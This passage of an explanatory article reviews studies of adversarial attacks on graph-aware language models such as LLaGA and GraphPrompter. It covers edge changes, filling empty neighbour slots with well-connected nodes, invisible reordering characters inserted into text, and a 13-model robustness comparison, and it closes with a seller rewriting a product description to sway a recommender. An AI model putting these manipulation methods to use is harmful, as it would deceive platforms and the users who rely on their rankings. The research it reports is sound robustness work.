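| Amazon products | LLaGA | 73.1% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Amazon products | GraphPrompter | 80.0% | 77.8% | 59.6% |

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that text attacks are the most effective across models, but on two of these datasets LLaGA lost more accuracy to changed edges. The comparison favours the text attacks because they could query the real model and adjust to its outputs, whereas the researchers planned the edge attacks on an ordinary GNN to save computation. GraphPrompter might be less robust against an edge attack designed for it.

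In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested the same two systems with 10% of edges changed. On Cora, the strongest evasion attack cut LLaGA's accuracy from 89% to 44%. When they instead used the altered graph to retrain the part of LLaGA that translates the graph for the language model, accuracy fell only to 79%.

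They also found a weakness specific to LLaGA. Its sequence has a fixed number of places for neighbours, for example ten, and placeholders fill the empty ones. The average paper in Cora has only about four neighbours, so an attacker can fill many of the empty places by linking the target to distant, well-connected nodes. This reduced accuracy to 30%.

Text attacks can meet the standard of unnoticeability used for images, because people can compare the original text with the altered version. Olatunji and colleagues inserted hidden characters that change the order in which software stores a text but not how it looks on screen. On the citation network CiteSeer, this lowered LLaGA's accuracy from 71% to 20% and GraphPrompter's from 70% to 27%.

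The broadest comparison so far is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*. They tested 13 models on graphs the models had not trained on, and measured the average share of accuracy lost:

| Type of model | Edges changed | Text changed |
|---|---|---|
| GNN makes the prediction | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| Language model reads a description of the graph | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Language model reads vectors made from the graph | 2.5% | 20.3% |

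When the edges changed, the language models could usually still rely on the target's unaltered text. Stronger language models withstood edge attacks better than an older one but lost more accuracy to text attacks. By contrast, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* found that edge attacks did more harm than text attacks in systems where a language model only prepares the features and a GNN makes the prediction.

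The average loss from edge attacks in *ZeroGAR* is low partly because some models had little accuracy to lose. Without any attack, LLaGA classified only 14.8% of Cora's papers correctly, about the same as random guessing among the seven topics. On an Instagram network with two categories, the strongest edge attack raised its accuracy from 21% to 35%, and such gains pull down the average loss. The edge attacks were also planned on a GNN, which gave them an advantage against models that use a GNN to make predictions.

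If recommenders that read product descriptions have the same weakness, the kettle's maker might not need fake accounts. It might only need to rewrite the kettle's description, which sellers are normally allowed to do.
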